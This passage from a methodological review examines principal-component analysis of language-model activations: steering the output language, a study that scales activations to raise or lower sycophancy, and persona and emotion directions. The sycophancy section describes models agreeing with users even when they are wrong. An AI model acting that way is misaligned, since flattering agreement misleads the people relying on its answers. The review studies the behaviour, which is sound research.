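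The component that separates the prompts may not be PC1. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for directions that determine which language a model writes in. The study covered seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, Srivastav recorded activations at the last token of each sentence in 10,000 or 20,000 translated pairs, pooled the activations from both languages, and computed 150 principal components at each layer.

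Srivastav then used the language labels to choose one of the 150 components. For each, he calculated *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two languages' mean scores divided by the typical spread within a language. He kept the component with the largest value and used the labels to set its sign. Centring preserves the difference between the languages because the sample contains both.

In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering towards Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for an equally large change in a random direction. Steering away from Chinese lowered the share to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for the random direction. These changes were large, at five times the average distance between the two languages along the component, but a change of only twice that distance still reduced the share to 0.3%.

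This is strong evidence that the chosen direction affects the output language. But the random control is a weak test of PCA, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions along which activations usually vary. Steering with the other 149 components would be a stricter comparison. Finding the direction also depended heavily on the labels, since PCA supplied the candidates but high variance did not identify which one represented language.

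### When centring removes the average effect

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair state the user's opinion and end with "Answer: (A)". In one, option A is the answer the user prefers, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when the prompt states no opinion.

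Chen and colleagues subtract the mean difference $\mu$ before running PCA, so their components describe how individual pairs deviate from the average sycophantic shift, not the shift itself. They keep 100 components for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 150 for Gemma 2 9B. A centred sample of 200 differences has at most 199 components with nonzero variance, so they keep about half of the possible components for Llama and Qwen and about three quarters for Gemma.

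To steer a model, they multiply the part of an activation inside the principal subspace by $\beta^2$ and the rest by $\beta$. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, the new activation is

$$\tilde h = \mu + \beta^2 P(h-\mu) + \beta(I-P)(h-\mu).$$

Values of $\beta$ above 1 generally made the models less sycophantic, and values below 1 made them more so. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between $\beta$ and the intended effect was 0.92. For the usual method, which adds multiples of the mean difference, the average correlation was −0.12.

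Rearranging the formula, however, shows that the intervention also uses the mean difference:

$$\tilde h = \beta h + (1-\beta)\mu + (\beta^2-\beta)P(h-\mu).$$

Since $\mu$ is the sycophantic activation minus the honest one, the middle term pushes towards sycophancy when $\beta$ is below 1 and towards honesty when it is above 1, which matches the pattern in the experiments. None of the reported comparisons isolates this term, so it is unclear how much of the control comes from the principal components. The term cannot easily explain the whole effect, because adding the mean difference alone did not give steady control. The result also depended heavily on the settings. With a less suitable number of components, the average rank correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.09.

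The components were only partly interpretable. Chen and colleagues fed the ten leading directions to each model's output stage to see which tokens they promoted. One end of these directions tended to promote words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "formally". The other end promoted a mixture of agreement words, such as "indeed" and "truly", and apparently unrelated code fragments, such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown". Chen and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as information about sycophancy.

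Even this may overstate how interpretable the components are. In the published lists, the agreement words appear only for Qwen, and the code fragments only for Gemma and Llama. The lists also combine tokens from ten components, so they do not show that any single component has reasoning at one end and agreement at the other.

### Components of a chosen set of prompts

The components in all these studies describe how activations vary across a particular set of prompts, not which features are most important to the model in general. The model determines the direction of each property, but the amount of variance the property produces depends on which prompts the researcher chose, just as the variance produced by code in a sample of ordinary text depends on how much code the sample contains. A property that is the same in every prompt cannot affect any component, even if the model always relies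 on it, so prompts written only in English would not produce Srivastav's language axis.

The choice of roles could have influenced the results in *The Assistant Axis* in the same way. In Qwen, one end of PC2 has the roles "swarm", "hive" and "egregore", which are all collective minds. A list with few or no collective minds might have given a quite different PC2.

The researchers repeated their analysis with 240 character traits instead of roles. PC1 again had assistant-like traits such as "calm" and "methodical" at one end and traits such as "flippant" at the other, which is good evidence that the contrast does not depend on one list of prompts. PC2 changed more. In Qwen and Llama it had separated collective from individual roles, but among traits it ran from analytical to intuitive. PC3 was more similar between Qwen and Llama for traits, with a correlation of 0.91, than for roles, with a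 correlation of 0.56.

Components from designed prompts may also account for only a small part of the variation in activations during ordinary use. The components of the role vectors explained 19% to 34% of the variance in the three models' activations on nearly 19,000 responses from a dataset of chat conversations. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

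Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they ran PCA on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough leading components to explain half of the variance, and removed these directions from every emotion vector. This made the measurements somewhat less noisy from token to token, although the main findings also held without it. The leading components of the neutral text were thus of little use for studying emotion, while PCA on the emotion vectors gave components that people could easily describe.
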